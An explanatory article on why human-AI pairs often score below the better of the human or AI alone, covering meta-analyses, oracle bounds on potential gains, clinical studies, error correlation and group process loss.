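# Why a human paired with an AI often does worse than the better of the two alone

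## The right baseline, and how human-AI pairs score against it

A human-AI pair is a person and an AI system that work on the same task and give one answer. Usually the AI makes a suggestion and the person decides. For example, a radiologist looks at a program's reading of a scan before writing the report, or a moderator sees a model's verdict on a hotel review before deciding whether to remove it. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on such pairs since 2020, and on average people do better with the AI's help than without it. Far fewer experiments also measured the AI's performance alone. In those, the pair did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

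To test for both augmentation and synergy, an experiment must measure the average scores of the human alone (H), the AI alone (AI), and the two together (HAI) on the same task. The pair shows *augmentation* if HAI > H, meaning the person did better with the AI's help. It shows *synergy* if HAI > max(H, AI), meaning the pair did better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Synergy is the harder test, because a weak human with a strong AI can improve a lot and still score below the AI.

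Whether augmentation or synergy matters depends on the alternatives to the pair. If law, ethics or safety rules out leaving a task to the AI, the only alternative is the human alone, so augmentation is the right measure. If the task could be handed to the AI, a pair without synergy costs more than the AI alone and does worse. The choice of measure also matters for *scalable oversight*, a set of methods that use AI to help humans judge AI work they could not judge well unaided. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) sets synergy, also called complementarity, as a goal for such methods.

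Experiments measure performance in different units, such as accuracy, error or quality ratings, so pooling their results requires a common scale. The usual one is *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. If people's test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the pair scores 5 points above the baseline, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

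### What pooling 106 experiments showed

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched three databases for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported results for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, covering 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, since an experiment with several kinds of AI help yields several comparisons. On average, pairs did better than humans alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the human or AI alone (g = -0.23, -0.39 to -0.07). Malone called the second result "our most surprising finding" in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

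The names for the two measures came from peer review. The manuscript had used the terms "strong" and "weak" synergy. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee objected that a strong AI that improves a weak human's performance gains nothing from the human, and noted that by that measure Google and Photoshop would also have synergy with their users. The referee suggested calling the weaker result "augmentation".

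Two further comparisons in the supplement help explain the loss. Pairs were 0.30 ahead of the AI alone, with an interval that just includes zero (-0.03 to 0.62), and 1.14 ahead of the worse of the two sources. So the average pair beat the human and was roughly level with the AI or above it, but still lost to the better of the two. This is possible because the better source changes from experiment to experiment. In 249 of the 370 comparisons the AI was stronger, and pairs tended to land between the human and the AI, falling short of the AI by 0.54. In the other 121 the human was stronger, and pairs tended to do better than both, beating the human by 0.46.

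Vaccaro and colleagues guess that this is because people who are better at the task may also be better at judging which of the AI's answers to accept, while people who are worse at it overrule good advice and accept bad advice. That judgment matters because the human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied. The pooled data fit this explanation but can't test it, because nobody randomly assigned strong or weak participants to the experiments.

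Results also differed by type of task. Most of the data, 336 effects, came from decision tasks, in which people chose among options or gave a number. On these, pairs did worse than the better of the two alone (g = -0.27). On creation tasks, in which people produced open-ended work such as text or images, the 34 effects averaged +0.19, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (-0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. The data support the conclusion that the losses come mainly from decision tasks, but 34 effects are too few to conclude that pairs have synergy on creation tasks.

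The overall loss is fairly robust. When Vaccaro and colleagues re-ran the analysis leaving out one effect, one experiment or one paper at a time, g stayed between -0.28 and -0.19. They found no signs that journals had favoured positive results for synergy, but they did find signs of this for augmentation, so the true gain over humans alone may be somewhat less than 0.64.

### Hotel reviews and birds

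Vaccaro and colleagues compare cases where the human is stronger with cases where the AI is stronger, using two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). When people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, humans alone got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the pair 69%. When people identified bird species in photographs, humans alone got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%. Only the task and people's skill at it differed, while the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy stayed the same.

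Cabrera and colleagues scripted the AI's answers rather than using a real AI, so its accuracy was the same in both tasks. Each participant labelled 30 items. The script made one mistake on the 20 ordinary items but did badly on the other ten, which were of two kinds: very short reviews and reviews full of exclamation marks in the hotel task, and look-alike wrens and woodpeckers in the bird task. It got two right in one group of five and one right in the other. Its overall accuracy was therefore 22 out of 30, or 73%, although participants read at the start that the AI was 90% accurate.

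About 25 people took part in each condition. In one of the two conditions with AI help, people saw only the AI's answers. In the other, when an item was of a difficult kind, they also saw how often the AI was right about that kind. The 69% and the 90% appear to come from this second condition, because its reported advantage over unaided people was 6 to 22 points for reviews and 0 to 16 points for birds, and adding the midpoints (14 and 8) to the unaided scores of 55% and 81% gives 69% and 89%. People who saw only the AI's answers did not do significantly better than unaided people on either task. The bird example is therefore a case of synergy for people who were told about the AI's weak spots, and their gain over unaided people was barely significant (p = 0.048).

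Participants in the hotel example could have scored higher without reading any reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so someone told that the AI is right 20% of the time about a certain kind of review can reverse its answer and be right 80% of the time. Copying the AI on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversing it on the ten flagged ones would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, compared with the participants' 69%. Cabrera and colleagues found no improvement on the flagged reviews, and suspect that people did not know what to do with the warning.

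A third task was labelling satellite images. People alone scored about 90%, far above the AI's 73%, so by the pattern of the meta-analysis this should have been the best case for synergy. But the three conditions did not differ significantly. A stronger human seems to help a pair, but one who is already very accurate leaves few errors for the AI to correct.

### Generative AI and the 2026 update

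Most of those 106 experiments used the older kind of AI, which classifies or predicts. The 2024 analysis gave some reason to hope that newer systems would do better. Its synergy figures rose by year of publication, from -0.56 in 2020 and -0.47 in 2021 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023.

The update does not support this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on generative AI only (systems that write text or make images). The data release of 26 October 2026 covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes. Augmentation was 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), close to the earlier figure, and synergy was -0.35 (-0.52 to -0.18). The two collections hardly overlap and cover different kinds of AI, so the change from -0.23 to -0.35 does not prove that pairs have got worse. But both collections show a shortfall, so it is hard to blame on one generation of clumsy tools.

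The synergy figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effects, from 54 experiments, because the rest did not include the AI working alone. More than nine in ten comparisons in this literature therefore cannot be used to tell whether the human improved on the AI, and the experimenters who included an AI-only condition may have chosen unusual tasks. Without eight outlier experiments, the figure shrinks to -0.20, which is still significantly below zero.

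AI agents also did nearly all of the work. They searched for papers, screened the abstracts, read the full texts and extracted the numbers, so a missed study or a misread design early on would carry through to the result. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each step, which they describe as a sanity check. An auditing agent from another model family also re-examined 30 papers per step. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full texts. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size, so the extracted numbers look more reliable than the selection of studies.

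The analysis of what separates good pairs from bad ones is even weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap across studies. The team treats the results, including a link between dividing the labour and better performance, as ideas for future experiments.

### People with an assistant against current models

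*AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of its experiments used models well behind those of late 2026. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, includes a small study of recent models. It places an AI agent in a job at a simulated company for one working day, with other language models as its colleagues. A judge model then grades the day against a list of checks, each covering one thing the agent had to do or avoid, such as getting a manager's approval before making an offer to a customer.

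Barres and colleagues also tested 54 professionals from business and finance in the same role. In the core study, 21 of them worked through eight tasks, half with a chat assistant running on OpenAI's Astra 6 and half without. In a second study, the other 33 did 28 further tasks, always with the same assistant. The table gives the share of checks met and, after the slash, the share of days on which every check was met.

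| | Core study, 8 tasks | Second study, 28 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 39.6% / 6.2% | not measured |
| People with the Astra 6 assistant | 59.6% / 24.4% | 58.7% / 19.8% |
| Astra 6 alone | 70.0% / 8.6% | 85.0% / 46.5% |
| Fable 5.2 alone (Anthropic) | 73.6% / 20.9% | 89.3% / 60.1% |
| Astra 6.2 alone (OpenAI) | 79.1% / 54.0% | 93.7% / 76.9% |

The assistant produced large augmentation on checks met, adding about 20 points overall and helping 19 of the 21 people. There was no synergy, since people with the assistant met 58.7% of checks in the second study, while the best models alone met around 90% or more. That gap is not a fair measure of synergy, because the assistant was weaker than those models. It ran on an older model, could not open spreadsheets or documents, and could take only a limited number of actions. The people were also at a disadvantage because they were new to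 the company and their clock ran at eight times normal speed, whereas an agent's turn took the same simulated time however much it read. Barres and colleagues call the human scores a floor.

The core study, where the tasks needed no spreadsheets, allows a fairer comparison between the pair and the assistant's own model. The pair met 59.6% of checks, while Astra 6 alone met 70.0%. But the pair completed 24.4% of workdays without a single failed check, compared with 6.2% for people alone and 8.6% for Astra 6 alone, which is a large synergy on this measure. That result calls for caution. The researchers picked the eight tasks partly because models tend to fail them on judgment, which lowers the model's score, and the model's figure comes from three runs per task. In the second study, the pair did worse on both measures. Still, the same workdays can count as a loss or a gain depending on the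 measure.

A referee of the 2024 meta-analysis argued that people keep a human in the loop for bail decisions or radiology because they fear rare, serious errors, which a comparison of averages doesn't capture. An AI might be more accurate than the pair on average but make a one-in-a-thousand mistake that does serious damage and that the pair would avoid. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended scores that weight errors by the harm they cause. The experiments they had pooled mostly reported plain accuracy, so the -0.23 describes average performance. Testing whether pairs do better on rare disasters would take far larger experiments, since a sample of 30 items will seldom contain one.

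### Does the baseline exaggerate the loss?

Comparing the pair with the better of the two alone is statistically suspect. The experimenter has only imprecise estimates of the human's and the AI's true scores, and she takes the higher one as the baseline. The higher of two such estimates is more likely than not to be too high by chance.

Suppose the human and the AI each have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on about 230 questions, which gives each estimate a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the two estimates equals their average plus half the difference between them. The expected average is 70%. If the estimates are independent, their difference has a standard error of 3 × √2, or 4.24 points, and its expected absolute value is about 0.8 times that, or 3.4 points. Adding half of this to 70% gives an expected maximum of about 71.7%. A pair whose true accuracy is also 70%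 will therefore seem, on average, to fall 1.7 points short of a baseline that is higher than either member's true accuracy.

The error is largest when the two sources are equally accurate, and it shrinks quickly as the gap between them grows. If the true scores are 70% and 65%, with the same noise, the maximum is too high by only a quarter of a point. At 70% and 60%, the excess is about a hundredth of a point, because the weaker source almost never scores higher by luck. The error also shrinks when the human and the AI answer the same questions, since a hard set of questions lowers both estimates.

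Neither meta-analysis corrects for this bias. Both use whichever source had the higher observed average as the baseline, and none of the referees in Nature Human Behaviour's published review raised the issue. A rough calculation suggests that pairs would still fall short after a correction. If the human and the AI were truly tied, the baseline would be about 0.11 too high in units of g with 25 people per condition, and about 0.06 too high with 100. If every experiment were small and tied, the bias could account for up to half of the -0.23. But ties were not typical. Where the AI was stronger, pairs scored on average 0.74 above the human and 0.54 below the AI, so the human and the AI were more than a standard deviation apart. Some experiments must have been close to a tie, so the true shortfall is probably a little smaller than the published one, but the bias is too small to explain the loss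 of 0.54 against stronger AIs.

The bias matters more when researchers take the maximum separately for each participant, because one person's accuracy over a few dozen answers is much noisier than a group average. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used this method in an experiment with AIs that were all 66% accurate. For someone who answers 50 questions and whose true accuracy equals the AI's, the baseline would be 2 to 3 points too high. The experiment compared AIs whose confidence was more and less informative, and an error that raises every baseline by a similar amount largely cancels out of such a comparison. But it would still distort a count of how many people achieved synergy.

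The bias works against the pair, so a positive result holds despite it. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports one from an experiment where people decided how much stock to order. The people working without a language model and the language model working without people both had advice from a conventional ordering algorithm. The better of these two scored 0.484, and people who also had the language model's advice scored 0.534, a gain of about 10%. The researchers tested the gain with a bootstrap, repeatedly resampling their participants and recalculating it, and got a one-sided p-value of 0.0001. This test at least accounts for uncertainty due to the choice of participants. A simpler safeguard is to pick the stronger source using a pilot or half of the data, then measure its performance on the rest.

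### What an average means for one application

Results vary across the experiments far more than chance would explain. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the heterogeneity statistic I² was 97.7%, which means that about 2% of the variation came from sampling error and the rest from real differences between experiments. In the 2026 update, I² was 93.8%. Because I² is a proportion, it doesn't show how large those differences are. The variance of the true effects does, and Vaccaro and colleagues put it at 1.19 in 2024, a standard deviation of about 1.1.

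That spread is very large relative to the average of -0.23. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly -2.4 and +1.9, so some pairs do far worse than the baseline and others far better. About 42% of the true effects would be above zero. The raw counts are similar, with 140 of 315 effects (44%) from decision tasks scored by accuracy showing synergy. Even among the comparisons in which the AI was stronger, the variance was just as large, and by the same calculation close to a third of the true effects would be positive.

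The narrow interval around -0.23 shows how precisely researchers know the average of the experiments they happen to have run. Individual results vary widely, so a hospital considering an AI for reading scans can learn little from that average except that it shouldn't assume synergy. It can't rely on the impressions of the people involved either. The professionals in *CoworkerBench* rated their assistant 4.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, but their guesses at their own scores were unrelated to their real scores and averaged 27 points too high. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations also tend to overestimate the systems they already have. She advises them to run a randomised test on their own work that compares people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

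## Finding out whether there is anything to gain

Comparing people alone, the AI alone and the two together can't be done until people are working with the AI. A simpler test can come first, in which the human and the AI answer the same cases separately and someone checks both sets of answers against the truth. The pair has something to gain from choosing between the answers if the two get different cases wrong, but not if they get the same ones wrong.

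Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran this test on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether a chatbot's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an order. The human answer to each question was the most common one among three paid raters who had no AI help. The AI was Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. These human committees got 62.5% right and Sonnet 65.3%, with the following overlap:

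| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Using the human's answer instead of the AI's would correct an error in the 12.7% of cases where only the human is right (the *opportunity*) and introduce one in the 15.5% where only the AI is right (the *risk*). An *oracle* is an imaginary selector that picks a correct answer whenever either source has one. It would score 78.0% here, because it fails only when both are wrong.

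The oracle is right wherever the AI is right and also on the opportunity cases, so it beats the AI by exactly the opportunity. By the same reasoning, it beats the human by exactly the risk. Its lead is smaller over the better of the two, so that lead is the smaller of opportunity and risk, which here is 12.7 points.

The opportunity can't exceed the AI's error rate, so an AI that is 96% accurate leaves at most four percentage points to gain. Shi and colleagues dropped several tests for this reason, including one on finding backdoors in code, where their screening model scored 95.8%. They kept only tasks on which that model scored below 70%, so work that AI already does well will offer less than 12.7 points. Committee size also matters. On factual questions that require a web search, individual raters averaged 71.2% and committees of three averaged 80.4%, so anyone planning to pair a single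 reviewer with an AI should test single reviewers.

### Why a coin looks like a good partner

An oracle score can overstate how much a pair could gain. The score of 78% suggests a possible gain of almost 13 points, but pairing Sonnet with a coin could give an even higher score. Suppose every question had two possible answers and Sonnet still got 65.3% right. A coin flip would be right on half of Sonnet's errors, which gives an opportunity of about 17% and an oracle score of nearly 83%. But a flip carries no information about the answer, and nothing about it shows whether it is right.

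The coin does well because its errors are independent of Sonnet's. In an appendix, Shi and colleagues define *excess joint error* as the share of cases both get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were independent. The human committees and Sonnet are both wrong in 22.0% of cases, compared with an expected 13.0% (37.5% of 34.7%), so their excess joint error is 9.0 points. The opportunity equals the human's accuracy times the AI's error rate, minus the excess joint error, which gives 21.7 - 9.0 = 12.7 points for the committees and 17.3 - 0 = 17.3 points for the coin. The appendix notes that more shared error means less opportunity if both accuracies stay the same. But a source that guesses also shares less error with the AI, which can more than make up for its lower accuracy.

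About half of the real questions had two possible answers. The table compares the committees with random guessing on six of the eight sets of tasks, using the questions that Shi and colleagues held out for testing. The last column is calculated from Sonnet's error rate.

| Question | Possible answers | Sonnet alone | Opportunity with human committee | Opportunity with random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
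| Which of two chatbot replies did the user prefer? | 2 | 53.4% | 17.0% | 23.3% |
| Is this AI's message deceptive? | 2 | 46.6% | 14.9% | 26.7% |
| Should the robot refuse this order? | 2 | 78.3% | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| Is this AI agent's behaviour suspicious? | 2 | 68.9% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Which of four statements about a culture are true? | 16 | 72.8% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| Factual questions | open | 81.2% | 10.0% | about 0% |

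On the four sets with two possible answers per question, the committees were right on about 36% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while random guessing would be right on 50%. The opportunity on these tasks is therefore not evidence that people have knowledge that Sonnet lacks. Luck explains little of the opportunity on the last two sets, where the committees corrected 40% of Sonnet's errors about cultures and just over half of its errors on factual questions.

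Considering risk as well as opportunity helps separate knowledge from luck. On the robot orders, the committees and the coin have almost the same opportunity, but the committees' risk is only 3.6%, while the coin's is 39%. When either the committee or the AI was right, but not both, the committee was right 74% of the time. The coin's share of such cases was 22%. On two-option questions, a coin's share always equals the AI's error rate. Across all 3,957 questions, the committees' share was 45%, compared with the 35% a coin would get against Sonnet. So people did know something, but siding with them in every disagreement would still have lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%.

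A pair therefore needs a signal of when the human is right. Suppose a rule uses the human's answer on a share *a* of the opportunity cases and a share *b* of the risk cases. The pair then scores 65.3 + 12.7*a* - 15.5*b*. The oracle has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. A rule that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of case has *a* = *b* and does worse than Sonnet. For the pair to beat Sonnet, *a* must be more than 1.22 times *b*, because the risk is 1.22 times the opportunity.

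The signal must also be visible before anyone knows the right answer. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that synergy can only be measured afterwards, so a doctor can't tell from a record of it whom to believe about the next patient. They add that researchers know little about whether such a record still holds after the AI is updated or the human has learned more.

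On the questions about cultures, the number of statements Sonnet marked as true helps predict whether Sonnet or the committee is right. When Sonnet marked more than one of the four statements as true, the committee was right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 and the committee in 20. Following the committee only when Sonnet marked more than one would raise accuracy from 72.8% to about 79%. This pattern came from examining the test answers, so it needs checking on new questions. It also reflects a quirk of the test, since 1,141 of the 1,227 questions have exactly one true statement. Telling Sonnet this might fix many of the same errors without any human.

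Signals that work on one task can fail on another. When Sonnet gave inconsistent answers over five attempts, the committees won 33 disagreements to 17 on the culture questions but lost 11 to 17 on reasoning puzzles. The selection rules that Shi and colleagues tested gained nothing on average over the better single source.

### Errors corrected and right answers spoiled

Once a pair exists, simple accounting shows where its gain or loss comes from:

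pair accuracy - AI accuracy = AI errors corrected - correct AI answers spoiled

In all other cases, the pair and the AI are either both right or both wrong, so those cases cancel out. The same equation holds with the human in place of the AI, and synergy requires a positive balance in both.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive conditions for synergy from this accounting. If the final decision always follows the human and the AI when they agree, synergy occurs exactly when decisions that side with the human against the AI are right more often than wrong, and so are decisions that side with the AI against the human. If the AI is the more accurate of the two, the first condition implies the second, so only the first needs checking.

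They applied the conditions to seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts, and both gains are in percentage points over the clinicians or the AI alone, whichever did better.

| Setting | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Pair | Oracle's gain | Pair's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
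| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 9.4 | -5.6 |
| Heart rhythm, ECG | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 9.9 | -3.6 |
| Knee lesions, MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 14.4 | -3.0 |
| Small-bowel inflammation, capsule endoscopy | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 8.9 | -0.5 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 12.0 | +1.6 |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 10.2 | +3.4 |
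| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 16.3 | +9.4 |

All seven settings had room for a gain of about 9 to 16 points, but only three pairs achieved any. The knee study had more room for a gain than the colorectal study, yet the knee pair did worse than the AI alone and the colorectal pair did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone. Pairs outperformed both in the three settings where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, and in none of the four where they were less accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in their meta-analysis.

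In the bleeding study, clinicians corrected 414 AI errors but replaced 702 correct AI answers with wrong ones over 5,149 decisions, a net loss of 288, or 5.6 points. The risk was 2.1 times the opportunity, so to beat the AI, clinicians had to keep their right answers at more than 2.1 times the rate at which they kept their wrong ones, setting aside the few cases where they departed from an answer they shared with the AI. They kept 85% of their right answers when the AI was wrong and 63% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, a ratio of 1.3. They could tell their right answers from their wrong ones to some extent, but not well enough to beat an AI that was so much more accurate than they were.

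In the four failures, clinicians lost mainly by keeping 59% to 84% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. They rarely gave in to a wrong AI, keeping 85% to 91% of their right answers when it contradicted them. These counts suggest a different explanation from that of Campagner and colleagues, who call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less likely to correct it. In the colorectal study, clinicians gave up 36% of their right answers, more than in any of the failures, but still achieved synergy because they kept only 23% of their wrong ones.

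These comparisons can't show what causes synergy, because the settings differ in many ways besides the relative skill of human and AI. Five of the seven used a simulated AI. The largest gain, for spinal fractures, came from seven orthopaedists and only 12 images.

The oracle is also not a strict upper limit, because people can reach an answer that neither source gave at first. In the X-ray study, the clinician's final decision was right in ten of the 14 cases where the clinician and the AI had both initially been wrong. But clinicians also abandoned 16 of the 177 right answers that they shared with the AI. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, treat the chance of reaching a new answer as a separate kind of potential. In their example, a radiologist suspects a malignant cancer and an AI finds no cancer. If the radiologist learns which regions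 of the scan the AI relied on, the two may arrive at the correct diagnosis, a benign tumour.

### Where the room comes from

Hemmer and colleagues trace the differences between human and AI errors to two sources. First, the human and the AI may have different information. A radiologist can talk to the patient, while an AI may have only the scan, and a car's driving assistant can use laser sensors that the driver has no access to. Second, they may differ in how well they can use the same information. People can learn a task from a few examples, while an AI can detect tiny variations in data. In one of their experiments, an AI estimated house prices from tables of data, and people saw its estimate together with a photograph of the house. The photograph increased both the potential gain and the gain people achieved, and the pair did better than either alone.

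Designers can deliberately give the human and the AI different information. In a field experiment on child protection, the agency gave its algorithm only a family's history, while caseworkers also saw the current concerns. The pair showed synergy, and *Better Together?* (2025) suggests that restricting the algorithm may have contributed. Similarly, a mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the more evidence the two share, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the pair can beat both alone. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a way to measure how much information each side's decisions contain that the other hasn't used.

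When two parties have different abilities, their errors are weakly correlated. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation was 0.41 between human and model errors and 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. An oracle choosing between a model and the human committee would score 78% to 79% on the held-out questions, compared with 75% for one choosing between the two models. The committees also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of tasks, although they were less accurate overall. But random guesses also produce uncorrelated errors, so some of the gap between 0.41 and 0.60 may come from people guessing.

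Better evidence comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They had 145 people and five image-recognition programs sort 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories, so a guess was seldom right. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a program, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. These correlations include confidence, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.41 and 0.60. The low correlation between a person and a program must reflect real differences in how they classify pictures, because random errors by people would lower the correlation between two people even more.

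Steyvers and colleagues used a statistical model to combine the answers, and tested when a person paired with a program did better than either a pair of people or a pair of programs. This happened only when the person and the program were about equally accurate. Their theory predicts some such limit even if human and program errors were uncorrelated, because a much weaker partner adds too little.

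Confidence was also a useful signal. On the most distorted pictures, combining only the chosen categories gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding people's ratings of their own confidence as low, medium or high raised this to 68.6%, and adding the program's confidence as well raised it to 72.2%.

The statistical model learned from pictures with known answers how far to trust each source. A person using an AI on a new kind of problem often has no such record. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a forecaster who knows how reliable her own forecasts are but only that the AI's are at least somewhat informative. They ask when she can use the AI's forecast and be certain of doing better than alone, which is a guarantee of augmentation rather than synergy. If her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, she can always do so by giving the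 AI a small enough weight. If they are positively correlated, she can do so only when

γ < δ × *n*

Here γ is the largest covariance (a measure of how much two quantities vary together) that her errors and the AI's might have, δ is the smallest covariance that the AI's forecasts and the truth might have, and *n* is the share of the variation in her forecasts that comes from error. If *n* is one tenth, γ must be less than a tenth of δ. The more accurate she is, the smaller γ must be. If she knew exactly how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth, any new information in them would help her.

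Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 for questions about future events and 0.22 for the results of 43 social science experiments. There are two reasons to treat the 0.96 with caution. The mean squared error was 0.514 for people and 0.451 for GPT-5, both worse than the 0.25 that someone would score by always answering 50%, if outcomes count as 0 or 1. Surprising events also push everyone's errors in the same direction, which raises the correlation even between forecasters who think differently.

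They also tried prompts designed to make GPT-5's errors differ from people's, such as asking it to predict and correct human mistakes. Only one prompt on one dataset made the correlation between GPT-5's errors and people's negative. Asking for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments changed it from 0.22 to -0.34. GPT-5's own squared error rose by about a quarter, but combining its forecasts with the human ones reduced error by 6% relative to the best human-only forecast, compared with 3% under the ordinary prompt.

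## How groups waste what their members know

In all seven clinical studies, the pair scored below what an oracle could have made of its two members' answers. Psychologists who study juries, committees and work teams call such a gap *process loss*. The idea comes from the American psychologist Ivan Steiner, who in 1972 described a group's performance with a simple equation:

actual productivity = potential productivity - losses from faulty process

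Potential productivity is the best result the members could achieve with the knowledge, skills and tools they have. Steiner attributed a group's shortfall from this potential to motivation, when people try less hard in a group than alone, and to coordination, when they try hard but combine their efforts badly. The French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann reported in 1913 that each person pulling a rope contributed less as the team grew. Some may have slacked off or pulled at different moments.

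The process loss was about 17 points in the knee study and about 7 in the spinal fracture study. Even a pair with synergy, like the one in the spinal fracture study, can have a process loss, because process loss is measured against the best the two could do together.

### Which kind of task a pair faces

A group's potential depends on how the task combines individual contributions into a joint result. Steiner described four ways a task can do this, and the last column gives examples with a person and an AI.

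| Type | How contributions combine | What sets the potential | Example with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | They add up | The sum of what members produce | Each reviews half of a pile of contracts |
| Disjunctive | One member's answer becomes the group's | The best member on each question | A doctor picks between her diagnosis and the AI's |
| Conjunctive | Every member must finish | The weakest or slowest member | A person must read every report the AI writes |
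| Discretionary | Members combine them as they like | The best weighting available | A forecaster averages her estimate with the AI's |

A person who must choose one answer after seeing an AI's suggestion faces a disjunctive task. The pair can succeed if either one has the right answer, so their potential is the oracle's score. Estimating a number, such as a house price, is a discretionary task. The pair's potential accuracy can then exceed that of the better estimate, because one estimate that is too high and one that is too low can average out close to the truth.

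In Steiner's equation, a group's process can only reduce its performance below its potential. The equation can't account for clinicians who reach a right answer that neither they nor the AI had at first, or for groups that do better than their best member.

### Hidden profiles

Members often bring more to a decision than a finished answer. Each may hold facts that the others lack, and the best choice may show only when the members put these facts together. Psychologists call such a task a *hidden profile*. The design comes from Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Students read about three fictional candidates for student body president and then met in groups of four to choose one. There were 16 facts about each candidate, which other students had rated in advance as good, neutral or bad. In one condition, every member read all of them.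 In another, each member read only ten facts per candidate:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 8 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad |
| What each member read | 2 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad | 4 good, 5 neutral, 1 bad | 1 good, 8 neutral, 1 bad |

A was the best candidate when all the facts were considered together, but B looked best to each member. Each of the four members had read a different two of A's good points, so the group had all eight. Every member had read all of A's bad points and all of B's good ones. In a third condition, the researchers split up A's good points in the same way but made two members lean towards B and two towards C. In every condition, the researchers told the students that others in their group might have facts they lacked.

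When everyone had all the facts, 15 of 18 groups (83%) chose A, compared with 7 of 38 (18%) when members had different facts. Discussion strengthened the initial error. In the condition that favoured B, the share of members who preferred B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after.

The size of this loss depends on how a group's potential is defined. By Steiner's definition the loss is enormous, because the members together had all the information they needed to find A. *Process gains in group decision making* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2011) instead measures potential by the average quality of members' decisions before they talk. About 23% of the members with partial facts preferred A at that point, so by this measure the groups lost only about five percentage points, and letting a randomly chosen member decide would have worked about as well.

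Later experiments repeated the result many times. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. Their main finding, as Sharika, Thaikkandi and colleagues (2024) report it in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, was that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the facts. The size of the effect depends on whether "eight times" refers to probabilities or to odds. If fully informed groups are right 80% of the time, groups with a hidden profile would be right 10% of the time if it refers to probabilities and 33% if it refers to odds. Two experiments from 2026 found 31% and 33% for groups without help, which fits odds better.

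### A manager, an AI and two suppliers

The same thing can happen to a person and an AI. Suppose a purchasing manager and an AI assistant are choosing between two software suppliers, A and B, and every advantage counts equally. B has four advantages, all listed in public reviews that the manager and the AI both have. A has five, but only one is in the reviews. The manager alone knows that A fixes faults quickly and that her staff can already use its program, because she has worked with A before. The last two advantages are in technical manuals that only the AI has processed. A's program works with the firm's accounting system, and it makes better backups.

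The manager and the AI therefore each count three advantages for A and four for B. Both recommend B, and their agreement looks like confirmation. But their combined facts include five advantages for A and four for B. An oracle would fail here too, because neither source has the right answer. A test that scores the two answers separately would record both as wrong and would not measure what the pair could gain by exchanging facts.

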